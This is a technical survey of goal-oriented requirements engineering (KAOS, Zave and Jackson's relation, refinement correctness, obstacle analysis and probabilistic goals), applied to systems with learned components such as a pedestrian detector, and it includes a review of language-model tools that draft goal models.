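# Goal-oriented requirements refinement for systems with learned components

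## Goals, requirements and learned components

Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a family of methods for working out what software must do. Analysts start with the goals people have for the whole system, which includes the software and the people, devices and sensors around it. They then break each goal into smaller ones until each is small enough for a single part of the system to take on. KAOS, which researchers in Belgium and the United States began to develop around 1990, is the most formal of these methods.

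KAOS dates from a time when programmers wrote software components by hand. Many systems now include a model trained on data, such as the network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. Whether KAOS still works for such a model depends on what analysts must be able to say about a component before they can assign it a goal.

### The world and the machine

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) starts by distinguishing the machine (the computer and program to be built) from the environment (the part of the world where the machine will be installed). For a lift controller, the environment includes the floors, shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. Customers care about the environment. They want the lift to come when someone presses the button, and they can say so without mentioning the machine.

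The machine interacts with the environment only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, such as the motor switching on or a floor sensor flipping on. The lift car's position is not a shared phenomenon, but the controller can still bring the car to the right floor because the environment has fixed properties that link the shared phenomena to what the customer cares about. In Jackson's example, the floor sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the controller runs the motor upwards, waits for the sensor to flip on, and cuts the power, and the car comes to rest 0.25 inches below the floor.

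Some of the statements in that story express wishes and others express facts, and Jackson insists on keeping them apart. Pamela Zave and Jackson turned the distinction into a general framework in their 1997 article "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, condenses their definitions. A requirement is a property that the customer desires. Domain knowledge covers the properties that the environment has with or without the machine. A specification is a wish too, but one that a programmer can implement directly, so it mentions only shared phenomena: when the sensor flips on, switch the motor off. One relation ties them together:

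D, S ⊢ R

Here D stands for the domain properties, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. If the machine satisfies S, and the world is as D describes it, then R holds. Jackson insists that this is a deduction, so R must be derivable from D and S without any further knowledge of lifts, whereas simply asserting "if D and S, then R" would add another belief about lifts. Zave notes in her own account of the article that the framework defines exactly what it means to complete the requirements work, so it also gives analysts a stopping rule.

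The deduction is sound only if D is true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde describes a handbrake that releases itself when the engine speeds up. The design assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioner also speeds it up, so on a hot day the software could meet its specification and still release the brake when the driver doesn't intend to move. He also cites a real incident, in which an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres aquaplane.

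### The vocabulary of KAOS

*Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation* (Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde, 1991) is an early statement of the goal-driven approach. It proposed modelling a system and its environment around goals and the agents responsible for them, concepts that usually drop out of the final specification. The approach is called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied" (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003, *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*). KAOS was not originally based on Zave and Jackson's relation, and by van Lamsweerde's account, the role of assumptions and domain properties in its arguments became apparent only after Jackson's work.

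In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde illustrates most of the terms with a train. A goal is a statement of what the system should achieve or maintain, for example that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. Satisfying it takes several agents, which are active parts of the system: the software controller, the speed sensor and the mechanism that drives the doors. A domain property is a statement of fact, for example that a train is moving exactly when its physical speed is not zero. People can negotiate, weaken or replace a goal, but not a domain property.

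Analysts refine a goal by asking how the system could satisfy it. This produces a set of subgoals that, together with the domain properties, should be enough to satisfy the parent goal. If there are several possible sets, the graph records each as an alternative. Analysts find broader goals by asking why a goal matters. Refinement stops at leaf goals, each of which a single agent can take responsibility for. KAOS calls a leaf goal a requirement if the agent is part of the software, and an environment assumption or "expectation" if the agent is a person or a device. The software has to rely on environment assumptions but cannot enforce them.

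In the train example, the requirement on the controller is to keep the door state at "closed" while the measured speed is not zero. The requirement refers to measured speed rather than motion because the controller has access only to a reading. The original goal therefore also depends on the sensor showing a non-zero reading whenever the train moves, and on the doors being physically shut whenever the door state is "closed". Van Lamsweerde writes this as R, E, D ⊢ G, meaning that requirements, expectations and domain properties together yield the goal. This is Zave and Jackson's relation with the duties of people and devices listed separately. The two relations use the word "requirement" for different things, which causes a good deal of confusion.

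| | Zave and Jackson | KAOS | Train example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want in the world | requirement | goal | The doors stay closed while the train moves |
| What is true of the world anyway | domain knowledge | domain property | The train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero |
| What the software must do | specification | requirement | The door state is "closed" while the measured speed is not zero |
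| What people and devices must do | part of the domain assumptions | environment assumption | The speed sensor gives a non-zero reading whenever the train moves |

In KAOS, an obstacle is a condition that could occur and would prevent the system from satisfying a goal. Where the stakes justify the effort, analysts can write goals, domain properties and obstacles in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times, and then prove that satisfying a set of subgoals is enough to satisfy their parent goal.

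Two related methods are better known and have a different focus. The i* method models a system as agents who depend on one another for goals, tasks or resources. The NFR (non-functional requirements) framework deals with qualities that have no clear-cut test, such as usability, and compares design options by how much each one helps or hurts those qualities.

### Use in industry

KAOS has only a limited record outside universities. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2004) reports on about 20 industrial projects in which a spin-off of his university applied the method. They ranged from a newspaper's back office to drug tracking, and a medium-sized project took three to eight person-months. The seven models whose size he gives contained between 56 and 640 goals. Most of the projects used no formal analysis, but the analysts found the formal refinement patterns useful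 as informal guides to missing goals. In most cases, the customers agreed that the resulting document was far better than what they had seen before. This account comes from the method's leading developer, who gives no comparison with projects run in another way.

Later evidence is hardly stronger. *Improving Requirements Engineering through Goal-oriented Models and Tools* (Ponsard and Darimont, 2017) describes how the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei adopted KAOS and its software tool, Objectiver. Darimont worked for the firm behind Objectiver. Huawei found the full method too complex and kept mainly the goals and the responsibilities. After three years, the tool had fewer than 30 active users in a company of more than 170,000 people, and a few pilot projects had tried the approach, too few to quantify any gain in quality or productivity.

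Mavin and colleagues examined goal-oriented research as a whole. According to Chuniversiteit's summary, *Does goal-oriented requirements engineering achieve its goal?*, 83.3% of the 120 case studies they found took place in artificial conditions. They also sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners. About two-thirds of respondents knew of formal goal-oriented methods, but few used them, and some of those who did worried about overhead and scalability.

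Practitioners who build AI systems also seem to favor notations other than KAOS. In the survey reported in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), more of them preferred UML, a general-purpose diagram notation. Some researchers still choose KAOS. *ArgRE* (2026), a framework for resolving conflicts between requirements, adopts it over two rival notations because its formal refinement links allow automatic consistency checks. These checks are also the best reason to try KAOS on learned components, since its track record provides little evidence.

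### A braking system with a trained detector

In one of Jackson's lift examples, the lift should cancel a passenger's request for a floor if that passenger gets out before reaching it. No controller could do this with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot detect which passenger pressed a button or which one left. Jackson therefore classes this as a problem of changing the environment and sets it aside. Today the obvious change would be to add a camera connected to a trained recogniser. Designers often add learned components so that software can respond to something that no simple sensor can measure.

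A learned component, often called a "learning-enabled component" (LEC) in the literature, is a component whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data. A learning-enabled system is a system with at least one learned component that affects whether the system meets its goals. Most such systems also contain a lot of ordinary code.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use an automatic braking system that reduces the mixture to two components. The first is a pedestrian detector, a trained model that takes in camera images and outputs the pedestrians it finds, each with a confidence level. The second is a braking controller with conventional, fixed logic, which applies the brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a preset safety threshold. The goal tree is just as small:

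- Parent goal: pedestrians cross the road safely.
  - Subgoal for the detector: always detect a pedestrian who is crossing.
  - Subgoal for the controller: always brake when the detector reports a pedestrian.
  - Domain property: the pedestrian is visible.

The second subgoal differs slightly from the original, which requires the controller to brake if a pedestrian is crossing. The controller has no camera and receives only the detector's output, so it can only be responsible for braking when the detector reports a pedestrian. The detector is then responsible for everything that concerns actual people in the road, and has the same role as the speed sensor in the train.

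Visibility is also a domain property only in a loose sense. Van Lamsweerde reserves that term for what always holds, for instance because of a natural law, and uses "domain hypothesis" for a factual assumption that may fail, as this one would in thick fog. Whether detection, braking and visibility together ensure a safe crossing has to be checked against the correctness conditions for refinements, because the tree doesn't include the car's speed or stopping distance. The detector is still the main problem. In simulation, Bennaceur and colleagues found that the car sometimes failed to brake, for example for small children.

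In KAOS, each leaf goal is meant to be a condition that somebody can write down and check against the part responsible for it. For software, Jackson requires a specification to reduce to rules like "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", where the machine can evaluate c entirely from the past history of shared phenomena. The controller's leaf fits this form, with c being a report from the detector within the safety threshold and e the command to brake. For the detector, e is the report of a pedestrian, and c would have to be a condition on pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows one. Nobody knows how to write that condition, which is why the engineers trained a model. They can state the goal in English, and a person can judge whether the detector got any one image right. R even follows from D and S, provided that S contains the sentence "the detector reports every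 visible pedestrian". But there is no rule about the detector's inputs that anyone could check the model against, and the engineers know its behaviour only from the images they have tried.

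## What makes a refinement correct

Anyone who draws the braking tree is claiming that detection, braking and visibility are together enough for a safe crossing. KAOS defines when such a claim is true. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde calls a refinement correct if it is complete, consistent and minimal. Let G be the parent goal, SG1 to SGn its subgoals, and Dom the known domain properties:

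- Complete: {SG1, …, SGn, Dom} ⊨ G. If all the subgoals and domain properties hold, the parent goal holds too.
- Consistent: {SG1, …, SGn, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals and domain properties do not contradict each other.
- Minimal: {all subgoals except SGi, Dom} ⊭ G, for every i. If the analyst drops any one subgoal, the parent no longer follows.

The symbol ⊨ means that the right side holds in every possible course of events where the left side holds, ⊭ means that the right side fails in at least one of them, and "false" stands for a contradiction.

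An incomplete refinement leads to missing requirements, and a non-minimal one leads to unnecessary requirements. Consistency matters because contradictory subgoals entail every statement, so they would pass the completeness test for any parent goal.

Analysts sometimes have reason to give up minimality. In van Lamsweerde's model of an ambulance service, dispatchers mobilize an ambulance by both fax and phone, although by a domain property either message is enough. One of the two subgoals is therefore redundant, but the second channel is presumably worth having in case the fax fails.

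### Goals in temporal logic

Checking these conditions rigorously requires goals written in temporal logic, where a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states:

- ◊T: T holds at some point from now on. ◊≤d T adds a deadline of d time units.
- □P: P holds from now on. □≤d P limits this to the next d time units.
- P W N: P goes on holding unless N comes about.
- P ⇒ Q: at every moment, if P holds then Q holds.

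An Achieve goal has the form C ⇒ ◊T, meaning that whenever condition C arises, target T must eventually follow. A Maintain goal requires a good condition to keep holding, as in □G or C ⇒ □G, and an Avoid goal requires a bad condition never to hold. The requirement on the train doors is a Maintain goal: MeasuredSpeed ≠ 0 ⇒ DoorsState = 'closed'.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, work with an Achieve goal for ambulances. An ambulance must reach the scene within 14 minutes of an incident report:

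Reported ⇒ ◊≤14 OnScene

They split it into two subgoals:

Reported ⇒ ◊≤1 Allocated

Allocated ⇒ ◊≤13 OnScene

Suppose a report comes in at noon. The first subgoal requires dispatchers to allocate an ambulance by 12:01, and the second requires it to arrive within 13 minutes of being allocated, so it arrives by 12:14. The refinement is therefore complete. It is also minimal, because without the first subgoal dispatchers might never allocate an ambulance, and without the second an allocated ambulance might never arrive. It is consistent because an ambulance that is allocated and arrives promptly satisfies both subgoals.

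A day without any incidents also satisfies the goals, which shows how weak the consistency condition is. The goals "after every report, send an ambulance" and "after every report, send nothing" are consistent because both hold if nobody ever reports anything. KAOS treats such pairs separately as potential conflicts, which are goals that contradict each other once some possible circumstance arises.

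The logic also doesn't establish whether the time limits are sensible, such as whether a dispatcher can choose an ambulance in one minute. Limits of five and nine minutes would pass just as well as one and thirteen, while two and thirteen would fail because they add up to 15. The formulas are also simplified. A single ambulance could satisfy them for two simultaneous incidents, so a full version has to specify which ambulance goes to which incident. The actual standard requires arrival within 14 minutes in only 95% of cases, which calls for a probabilistic version of the conditions.

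### Patterns with a proof attached

Proving every refinement with a theorem prover requires an expert, and a failed proof gives little clue about what is missing. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) introduced a lighter method, in which a general pattern is proved once and analysts reuse it by substituting their own conditions for its letters.

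| Pattern | Parent goal | Subgoals and domain properties |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone-driven | C ⇒ ◊T | C ⇒ ◊M; M ⇒ ◊T |
| Case-driven | C ⇒ ◊T | C ∧ Case1 ⇒ ◊T1; C ∧ Case2 ⇒ ◊T2; T1 ∨ T2 ⇒ ◊T; exactly one case holds |
| Guard introduction | C ⇒ ◊T | C ⇒ ◊D; C ∧ D ⇒ ◊T; C ⇒ C W T |
| Divide and conquer (simplest form) | C ⇒ □(G1 ∧ G2) | C ⇒ □G1; C ⇒ □G2 |

The ambulance split is milestone-driven, with allocation as the milestone M and deadlines added. Further down the same model, the analysts apply the case-driven pattern to the goal of mobilizing an ambulance, which is either on the road or at its station. Van Lamsweerde's diagram of this pattern has T1 ∧ T2 (T1 and T2) where the table has T1 ∨ T2 (T1 or T2). The diagram must contain a misprint, because only one case occurs, so only one of the two targets has to be reached, and the parent goal would not follow if the pattern required both.

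Guard introduction is the least obvious of the four. Here C is the starting condition and D is a guard that must hold before the system can move on to T. Suppose C holds. By the third subgoal, C persists unless T comes about. If T comes about, the parent goal is satisfied. Otherwise, C holds forever. The first subgoal guarantees that D holds at some point, so C and D then hold together, and by the second subgoal, T comes about after all.

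Van Lamsweerde shows why this is useful with the example of a train that must move from one block of track to the next. An analyst has written two subgoals: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train facing a "go" signal moves on. Matching them against the pattern reveals the missing third subgoal, which is that the train must wait on its block until it moves to the next one.

A program called a SAT solver can find the same gap without any pattern. It searches for a course of events in which all the subgoals and domain properties are true and the parent goal is false:

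SG1 ∧ … ∧ SGn ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

In the train example, the solver produced a scenario in which the train rolls back to the previous block before the signal changes. Such a counterexample is often more useful to an analyst than a failed proof. But the solver examines only a limited number of objects and steps, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the refinement has no gaps.

### Generating obstacles

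An obstacle to a goal G is a condition O that meets two requirements:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

An obstacle to a goal is a condition O that can happen and that, given what is known about the domain, rules out the goal. Analysts can derive obstacles systematically. They start from the negation of the goal and look for a domain property "A ⇒ B" where B matches part of the formula. They then replace that part with A, which gives a more specific way for the goal to fail, and repeat until the conditions are specific enough to assess.

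Cailliau and van Lamsweerde apply this to the last leg of the ambulance's journey:

1. The goal is Mobilized ⇒ ◊≤11 OnScene. A mobilized ambulance arrives within 11 minutes.
2. Its negation is ◊(Mobilized ∧ □≤11 ¬OnScene). At some point there is a mobilized ambulance that stays away from the scene for the next 11 minutes.
3. A domain property says OnScene ⇒ ¬InTrafficJam. An ambulance at the scene is not in a traffic jam, so an ambulance in a traffic jam is not at the scene.
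4. Substitution gives the obstacle ◊(Mobilized ∧ □≤11 InTrafficJam). A mobilized ambulance sits in a traffic jam for 11 minutes.

This formula doesn't cover every missed deadline. An ambulance that loses six minutes in a jam and then needs another eight to drive to the scene misses its deadline without satisfying the formula. Covering that case would require an additional domain property about driving times.

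Repeating the derivation with other properties produces a tree of obstacles. In van Lamsweerde's version, the ambulance can also break down or get lost, and it gets lost only if the crew doesn't know the area and the GPS isn't working. A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them occurs:

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

Van Lamsweerde describes a semi-automatic technique for building such a set. A model checker, which explores the possible behaviours of a formal model, finds one course of events that violates the goal and one that satisfies it. A learning program then proposes conditions that cover the first and exclude the second. The analyst picks one as an obstacle, the tool adds its negation to the known properties, and the cycle repeats until the goal follows from those properties. Even then, van Lamsweerde notes, the set is complete only relative to what is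 known about the domain.

### The braking tree without visibility

Bennaceur and colleagues state their braking tree in words, so testing it means choosing formulas. It is easiest to start with a simpler parent goal than a safe crossing: whenever a pedestrian is crossing, the car brakes, or Crossing ⇒ Brake. Taken literally, the two subgoals are:

Crossing ⇒ Detected

Detected ⇒ Brake

The parent follows from these two alone. The visibility property does no work, and deleting it changes nothing. None of the three conditions would alert the analyst to this, because minimality tests only the subgoals. But the first subgoal now requires a detector that relies on a camera to report people whom the camera cannot see. A more reasonable version covers only visible pedestrians, and then the domain property is needed:

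Crossing ∧ Visible ⇒ Detected

Detected ⇒ Brake

Crossing ⇒ Visible (domain property)

Given the third line, a crossing pedestrian is visible, so the detector reports the pedestrian and the car brakes. Without that line, the argument fails at its first step. If a pedestrian crosses in thick fog, the detector reports nothing and the car drives on. Both subgoals are true, the first because it covers only visible pedestrians and the second because there was no report to act on, but the parent goal is false.

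Restoring the property repairs the proof but doesn't define "visible". Bennaceur and colleagues simulated 50% fog, which they consider plausible in real use, and their original detector consistently missed children. After they trained it on additional images of child pedestrians, the rate of successful braking in that fog rose from 0% to 100%. The foggy images had therefore contained enough information, and the original detector was at fault. If the engineers had defined "visible" as "detectable by our current model", the detector's subgoal would have been true by definition and the proof worthless. The definition has to refer to the environment, using conditions such as fog density and distance.

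The tree is an incomplete refinement of "pedestrians cross the road safely", even with perfect visibility and a perfect detector, because it leaves out stopping distance. Braking does not make a crossing safe if the vehicle is too close to stop in time, and some of the failures in the simulations occurred at short range.

### Valid proofs from false premises

The Warsaw landing shows how little a completeness proof can be worth. In van Lamsweerde's simplified reconstruction, the goal is to enable reverse thrust as soon as the plane is moving on the runway, and the design infers that motion from the wheels:

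MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning (assumption about the world)

WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsState = 'turning' (expectation on the sensor)

WheelsState = 'turning' ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled (requirement on the software)

Here ⇔ means "exactly when" and ○ means "in the next state". A theorem prover would confirm that the goal follows from these three lines, even though the first line is false when the tyres aquaplane.

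A false domain property can also cause an analyst to miss the obstacle that would show it is false. Wheels that are aquaplaning do not turn. Together with the first line, this implies that a plane moving on the runway never aquaplanes. "Moving and aquaplaning" then contradicts Dom, so it fails the second requirement in the definition of an obstacle, and the analyst rules it out as impossible.

Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to treat doubtful assumptions like goals and look for conditions that would make them false. To test the assumption "a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels", the analyst negates it and asks what turning wheels require. The wheels must be out, they must not be broken, and the plane must not be aquaplaning. Negating the last condition gives the Warsaw obstacle. The method leads the analyst to look for such conditions, but somebody who knows about aquaplaning has to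 supply that one.

Searching for failures in simulation has a similar limit. Bennaceur and colleagues explored only the factors they had written into their scenario generator, which in the reported experiments were mainly pedestrian size, clothing and weather. They explicitly do not claim to find every failure possible in the real world.

### Goal models drafted by language models

Drafting goal models is slow, and several recent tools use a language model to do it. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of interviews about software and had it extract the goals and link them into a graph. The model missed 76 of the 249 goals that the human interviewers had listed, and found 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. The researchers then judged whether one goal refined the other in a sample of 550 pairs, some linked by the model and some not. The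 model was right in 72.2% of cases. This judgement is hard even for people. The two researchers at first agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they had to write four rules before their agreement became substantial.

Even a score of 100% would not show that any refinement was complete. Completeness is a property of a whole set of subgoals, and the researchers judged one parent and one child at a time. Every link to a parent can be right while an essential subgoal is missing, as in the train example, where both of the analyst's subgoals would have passed.

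Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, go further and generate what they call KAOS goal models from a short project description. Five copies of a language model, each with a prompt that favours one quality such as safety or efficiency, propose requirements and negotiate over conflicts. The tool then merges the results into a graph and runs several checks:

- The graph has no cycles, and every low-level goal has a parent.
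- The requirements contain no numerical or true/false contradictions.
- A language model judges which clauses of an industry standard the requirements satisfy.

The second check covers part of consistency. The tool also merges requirements with nearly identical wording, which removes some redundancy but does not test minimality. No check tests whether the subgoals entail their parent. In the headline result, QUARE covers 98.2% of the clauses in the standards, against about 48% for two rival tools, though a clause counts as covered even if the requirements satisfy it only partially. This usefully measures a different kind of completeness, since analysts can find topics they forgot by consulting a standard. But a language model did the scoring, and when people rescored a sample of requirements on other criteria, QUARE's lead in verifiability shrank from about one point on a five-point scale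 to about a quarter of a point.

QUARE's own worked example shows that its checks can accept a refinement with a missing subgoal. The parent goal is "Ensure safe and efficient sensor fusion", where sensor fusion means combining the readings of a car's sensors into one picture. The three subgoals require a fast result within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, a thorough check within 500 milliseconds when something looks anomalous, and continued use of the fast result while that check runs. A program that produced a wrong picture every 20 milliseconds could satisfy all three. QUARE accepts the refinement because the graph is well formed and the verifying model marks the timing clause as met. The experiments used a small model from July 2024, so a current one would probably write better subgoals, but the checks would still not detect a missing one.

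QUARE also uses the name KAOS for a much simpler method than the original. Cheng and colleagues describe KAOS as a hierarchy with strategic, tactical and operational levels. Van Lamsweerde's graphs have as many levels as they need to reach leaf goals, and they include the domain properties on which a refinement depends. In QUARE, each requirement is a record with an identifier, a description, a quality, a level and a rationale. The record has no field for a formula, a domain property or a responsible agent, so stating the completeness condition for QUARE's output would require adding information. *ArgRE*, from largely the same group, gives temporal-logic annotations as a reason for choosing KAOS, but its agents fill in the same five fields.

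Other tools keep more of the original idea. *Language models are robotic planners* (2024) turns a language model's plan for a task, such as opening a bathroom window, into a goal graph. A filled circle marks a complete refinement, and an open one marks a refinement that may lack subgoals. The circles record a judgement about completeness but don't prove it. *The SysML/KAOS Domain Modeling Approach* (2017), which predates these language models, attaches a separate domain model to each level of the goal diagram.

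*Event-B Agent* (2026) comes closest to a real test. It works in Event-B, a formal language in which developers replace an abstract model step by step with more detailed ones and prove that each step preserves the properties already established. A language model proposes how to divide up the steps, along with the statements that link each detailed model to the abstract one. These proposals may be wrong, so a model checker first searches them for counterexamples and contradictions, and the tool then attempts the proofs that involve them before any others. The steps refine models of a system instead of goals, but a goal-modelling tool could similarly use a language model to suggest subgoals and a prover to test the entailment. Such a tool would catch the missing subgoal in the train example, but it would still approve the Warsaw design unless someone had given it information about aquaplaning.

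## How goals are given numbers

An entailment test shows only whether the subgoals guarantee the parent goal. Few real goals require a guarantee. The ambulance standard allows late arrivals in up to 5% of cases, and a typical goal for a mine's pump controller is that the mine should be flooded for no more than one working shift in a thousand. Analysts also have to choose between designs that fall short of a goal by different amounts, so they need a way to measure the shortfall.

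The obvious approach is to score every goal, but the scores have no clear meaning and nobody can check the inputs. An analyst might rate a design 0.7 on "fast call taking" and 0.5 on "ambulance availability", give "fast mobilization" a weight of 3 and "close mobilization" a weight of 5, and average upwards until the top goal, "fast intervention", has a score too. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, ask what such a score means. A score of 0.7 for "fast intervention" could mean that the ambulance arrives on time in 70% of cases or that it takes 30% longer than people would like, and the calculation doesn't settle which. Even if a service built the design and ran it for a year, its call records would not show that the weights should have been 3 and 4.

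The NFR framework uses qualitative labels such as "++" and "--", which avoid false precision but soon stop being informative. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* gives the example of a meeting scheduler that finds out when people are free, either by emailing them or by reading their electronic calendars. Email is slow but accurate, and calendars are fast but often wrong. When he combines the labels up to the top goal, both options come out as "undetermined".

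He then tries a compromise that keeps the weights but calculates each score from something countable. One goal is to bother participants as little as possible. The ideal is 0 interactions, the most anyone will accept is 4, and email takes 2, so email scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Across all the goals, email scores 0.74 and calendars 0.55. People can now check the scores, but the weights are still opinions, and changing them can change the result. If the analyst swaps the weights for accuracy (0.5) and speed (0.3), both options score about 0.66.

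### Quality variables and objective functions

Letier and van Lamsweerde drop the weights and annotate goals with quantities from the world. A quality variable is a random quantity with a definition and a sample space, which is the set of cases it ranges over. For the top ambulance goal, the variable is response time. Its sample space is the set of reported incidents, and its value is the time from the first report to the arrival of the first ambulance. An objective function is a quantity computed from quality variables that the designers want to maximize or minimize, usually with a target:

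| Objective function | Definition | Target | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-minute response rate | P(response time ≤ 8 min) | 50% | 35% |
| 14-minute response rate | P(response time ≤ 14 min) | 95% | 80% |

A rate of 0.93 means that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes in 93 of every 100 incidents, which anyone with the call log can check. Choosing the objective function still takes judgement. Letier and van Lamsweerde mention average response time as an alternative, but a service could improve its average by shortening trips that were already short, while callers on the edge of town waited as long as before.

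Analysts find the variables by going through the conditions that a goal imposes. For example, one subgoal requires dispatchers to mobilize an ambulance to the incident's location within three minutes, and to pick one less than 11 minutes away. This gives four variables: whether they mobilize an ambulance, how long they take, whether they send it to the wrong place, and how far away the ambulance is.

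The sample space must be chosen as carefully as the variable. In the mine, an alarm should sound if and only if the water is above a limit. Letier and van Lamsweerde count missed alarms per occasion on which the water becomes critical, with a target of at most 1 in 10,000, and false alarms per eight-hour shift, with a target of at most 1 in 1,000. They use different bases because the two errors affect different parent goals. A missed alarm endangers a miner when the water rises, while a false alarm makes the mine lose a shift. A pedestrian detector can also make both kinds of error.

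### Refinement equations

A refinement equation links the quality variables of a parent goal to those of its subgoals. For the top ambulance goal there are two:

ResponseTime = MobilizationTime + Distance + Delay

IncidentDropped = NoAmbulanceMobilized or WrongDestination or AmbulanceNeverArrives

Distance is the expected driving time from the ambulance's starting point, and Delay is the difference between the actual and expected driving times. The equations are specific to each refinement of the goal, because a different set of subgoals needs different equations. Countermeasures also change the equations. For example, if the service sends a second ambulance whenever the first one fails, the response time for those incidents becomes twice the sum above, plus the time it takes to notice the failure.

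Some relationships are more complicated than a sum. Letier and van Lamsweerde model the distance to the nearest ambulance by assuming that ambulances are scattered evenly over a square town. If n ambulances are free and the dispatcher's records show them as free, the chance that at least one is inside an area covering a fraction a of the town is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With ten ambulances and a tenth of the town, this is 65%. If the records wrongly show one of the ten as busy, the chance falls to 61% and the expected driving time rises.

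To get from the equations to a response rate, analysts need the whole distribution of each variable at the bottom of the graph. Averages are not enough, because the target is about the slow cases. For two independent delays, the probability density of their sum is

pdf₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ pdf₁(i) · pdf₂(x − i) di

The total is x if the first delay is i and the second is x − i, and the integral sums over every way of splitting x. Suppose taking a call and allocating an ambulance each take 60 seconds on average, and the service allows four minutes for the two steps together. Suppose also that both times are exponentially distributed, with many short times and a few very long ones. The average total is two minutes, half the limit, but the two steps finish in time in only 90.8% of cases.

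### Three designs for an ambulance service

Letier and van Lamsweerde use their model to compare the London Ambulance Service's old paper-based system with two automated ones, S1 and S2. S1 automates call taking and allocation. S2 also sends instructions to crews through terminals in the ambulances instead of by radio.

| | Paper-based | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean call-taking time | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
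| Mean allocation time | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean allocation distance error | 90 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean mobilization time | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to notice a failed mobilization | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| 8-minute response rate | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| 14-minute response rate | 84% | 93% | 95% |

Only S2 reaches both targets. The terminals save 30 seconds on every mobilization, but dispatchers lose radio contact with the crews and take twice as long to notice that a mobilization has failed. Since only 1% of mobilizations fail, the trade-off is worthwhile.

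The inputs are plausible but fictitious, and Letier and van Lamsweerde intend the results only for comparing designs. Even that comparison is sensitive to the assumed error rates. S2 beats S1 by two percentage points on the 14-minute rate, assuming S2 has the same error rates as the paper-based system. In that system, dispatchers wrongly believe an ambulance is free in 1% of cases and busy in 2%, and 1% of mobilizations fail. If those rates rise to 5%, 10% and 10%, S2 drops to 90% and 45%, worse than S1 with the original error rates. New terminals could well cause such errors in S2 alone, since crews may press the wrong button.

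Unlike a weighted score, the model can at least be shown to be wrong, because a service can time its current operations to test the equations and assumed distributions before it buys anything.

### From a system target to a limit on one component

When a software agent is responsible for a goal, Letier and van Lamsweerde treat the estimate for that goal as a quantitative requirement. The results for S1 and S2 depend on call takers needing 50 seconds on average with the new screen, so that average becomes a usability requirement for the screen's designers.

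The equations can also be used in the other direction, to turn a target for two steps into a limit on one of them. Suppose the service wants to meet the four-minute limit on call taking and allocation in 95% of cases, and call takers need 60 seconds on average, which cannot be reduced. Solving for the average allocation time gives 40 seconds, which is the limit the allocation software must meet. This limit depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, so software that averaged 40 seconds but occasionally hung for five minutes could miss the target.

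Letier and van Lamsweerde propose the same calculation for the records of which ambulances are free. They would fix every other estimate for S2 and solve for the highest rates of "wrongly free" and "wrongly busy" that still give response rates of 52% and 95%. They don't work out the answer, but error rates of 1% and 2% must be one solution, since the model produced those response rates from them.

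Such a limit does not specify how the component works inside, which makes it useful for the pedestrian detector. Engineers can derive the share of crossing pedestrians that the detector may miss, and then count how many it does miss, without needing a rule about pixels.

### Required and estimated satisfaction

To work with distributions, analysts need extra variables, custom equations for many refinements, and mathematical software to compute the integrals. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde propose a simpler scheme, in which each goal has a single probability.

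They define the probability of satisfaction of a goal C ⇒ ◊T as a proportion. Of all the possible behaviours of the system in which C arises, it is the share in which T follows. If crews respond to three out of four allocations, the goal of mobilizing allocated ambulances has a probability of 0.75. Days without incidents therefore no longer count. Three further definitions build on this one:

- The required degree of satisfaction (RDS) is the lowest probability that is acceptable for the goal. It comes from stakeholders, regulations or standards, and is 0.95 for the top ambulance goal.
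- The estimated probability of satisfaction (EPS) is the probability that analysts compute from the goal model and its obstacles.
- The severity of violation is RDS − EPS. If it is positive, the system misses its target.

In probabilistic temporal logic, the ambulance goal is written Reported ⇒ Pr≥0.95 [◊≤14 OnScene], where 0.95 is the required degree. An ordinary goal is the special case where the required degree is 1.

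Estimates enter at the bottom of the obstacle trees, ideally from statistics on past operations, and a few rules carry them upwards:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Obstacle that requires both sub-obstacles | P(O) = P(SO1) × P(SO2) × P(O given both) |
| Obstacle that either sub-obstacle can cause | P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(SO1) × P(O given SO1)) × (1 − P(SO2) × P(O given SO2)) |
| From an obstacle to the leaf goal | P(G) = 1 − P(O) × P(not G given O) |
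| Milestone-driven or divide-and-conquer refinement | P(G) = P(SG1) × P(SG2) |
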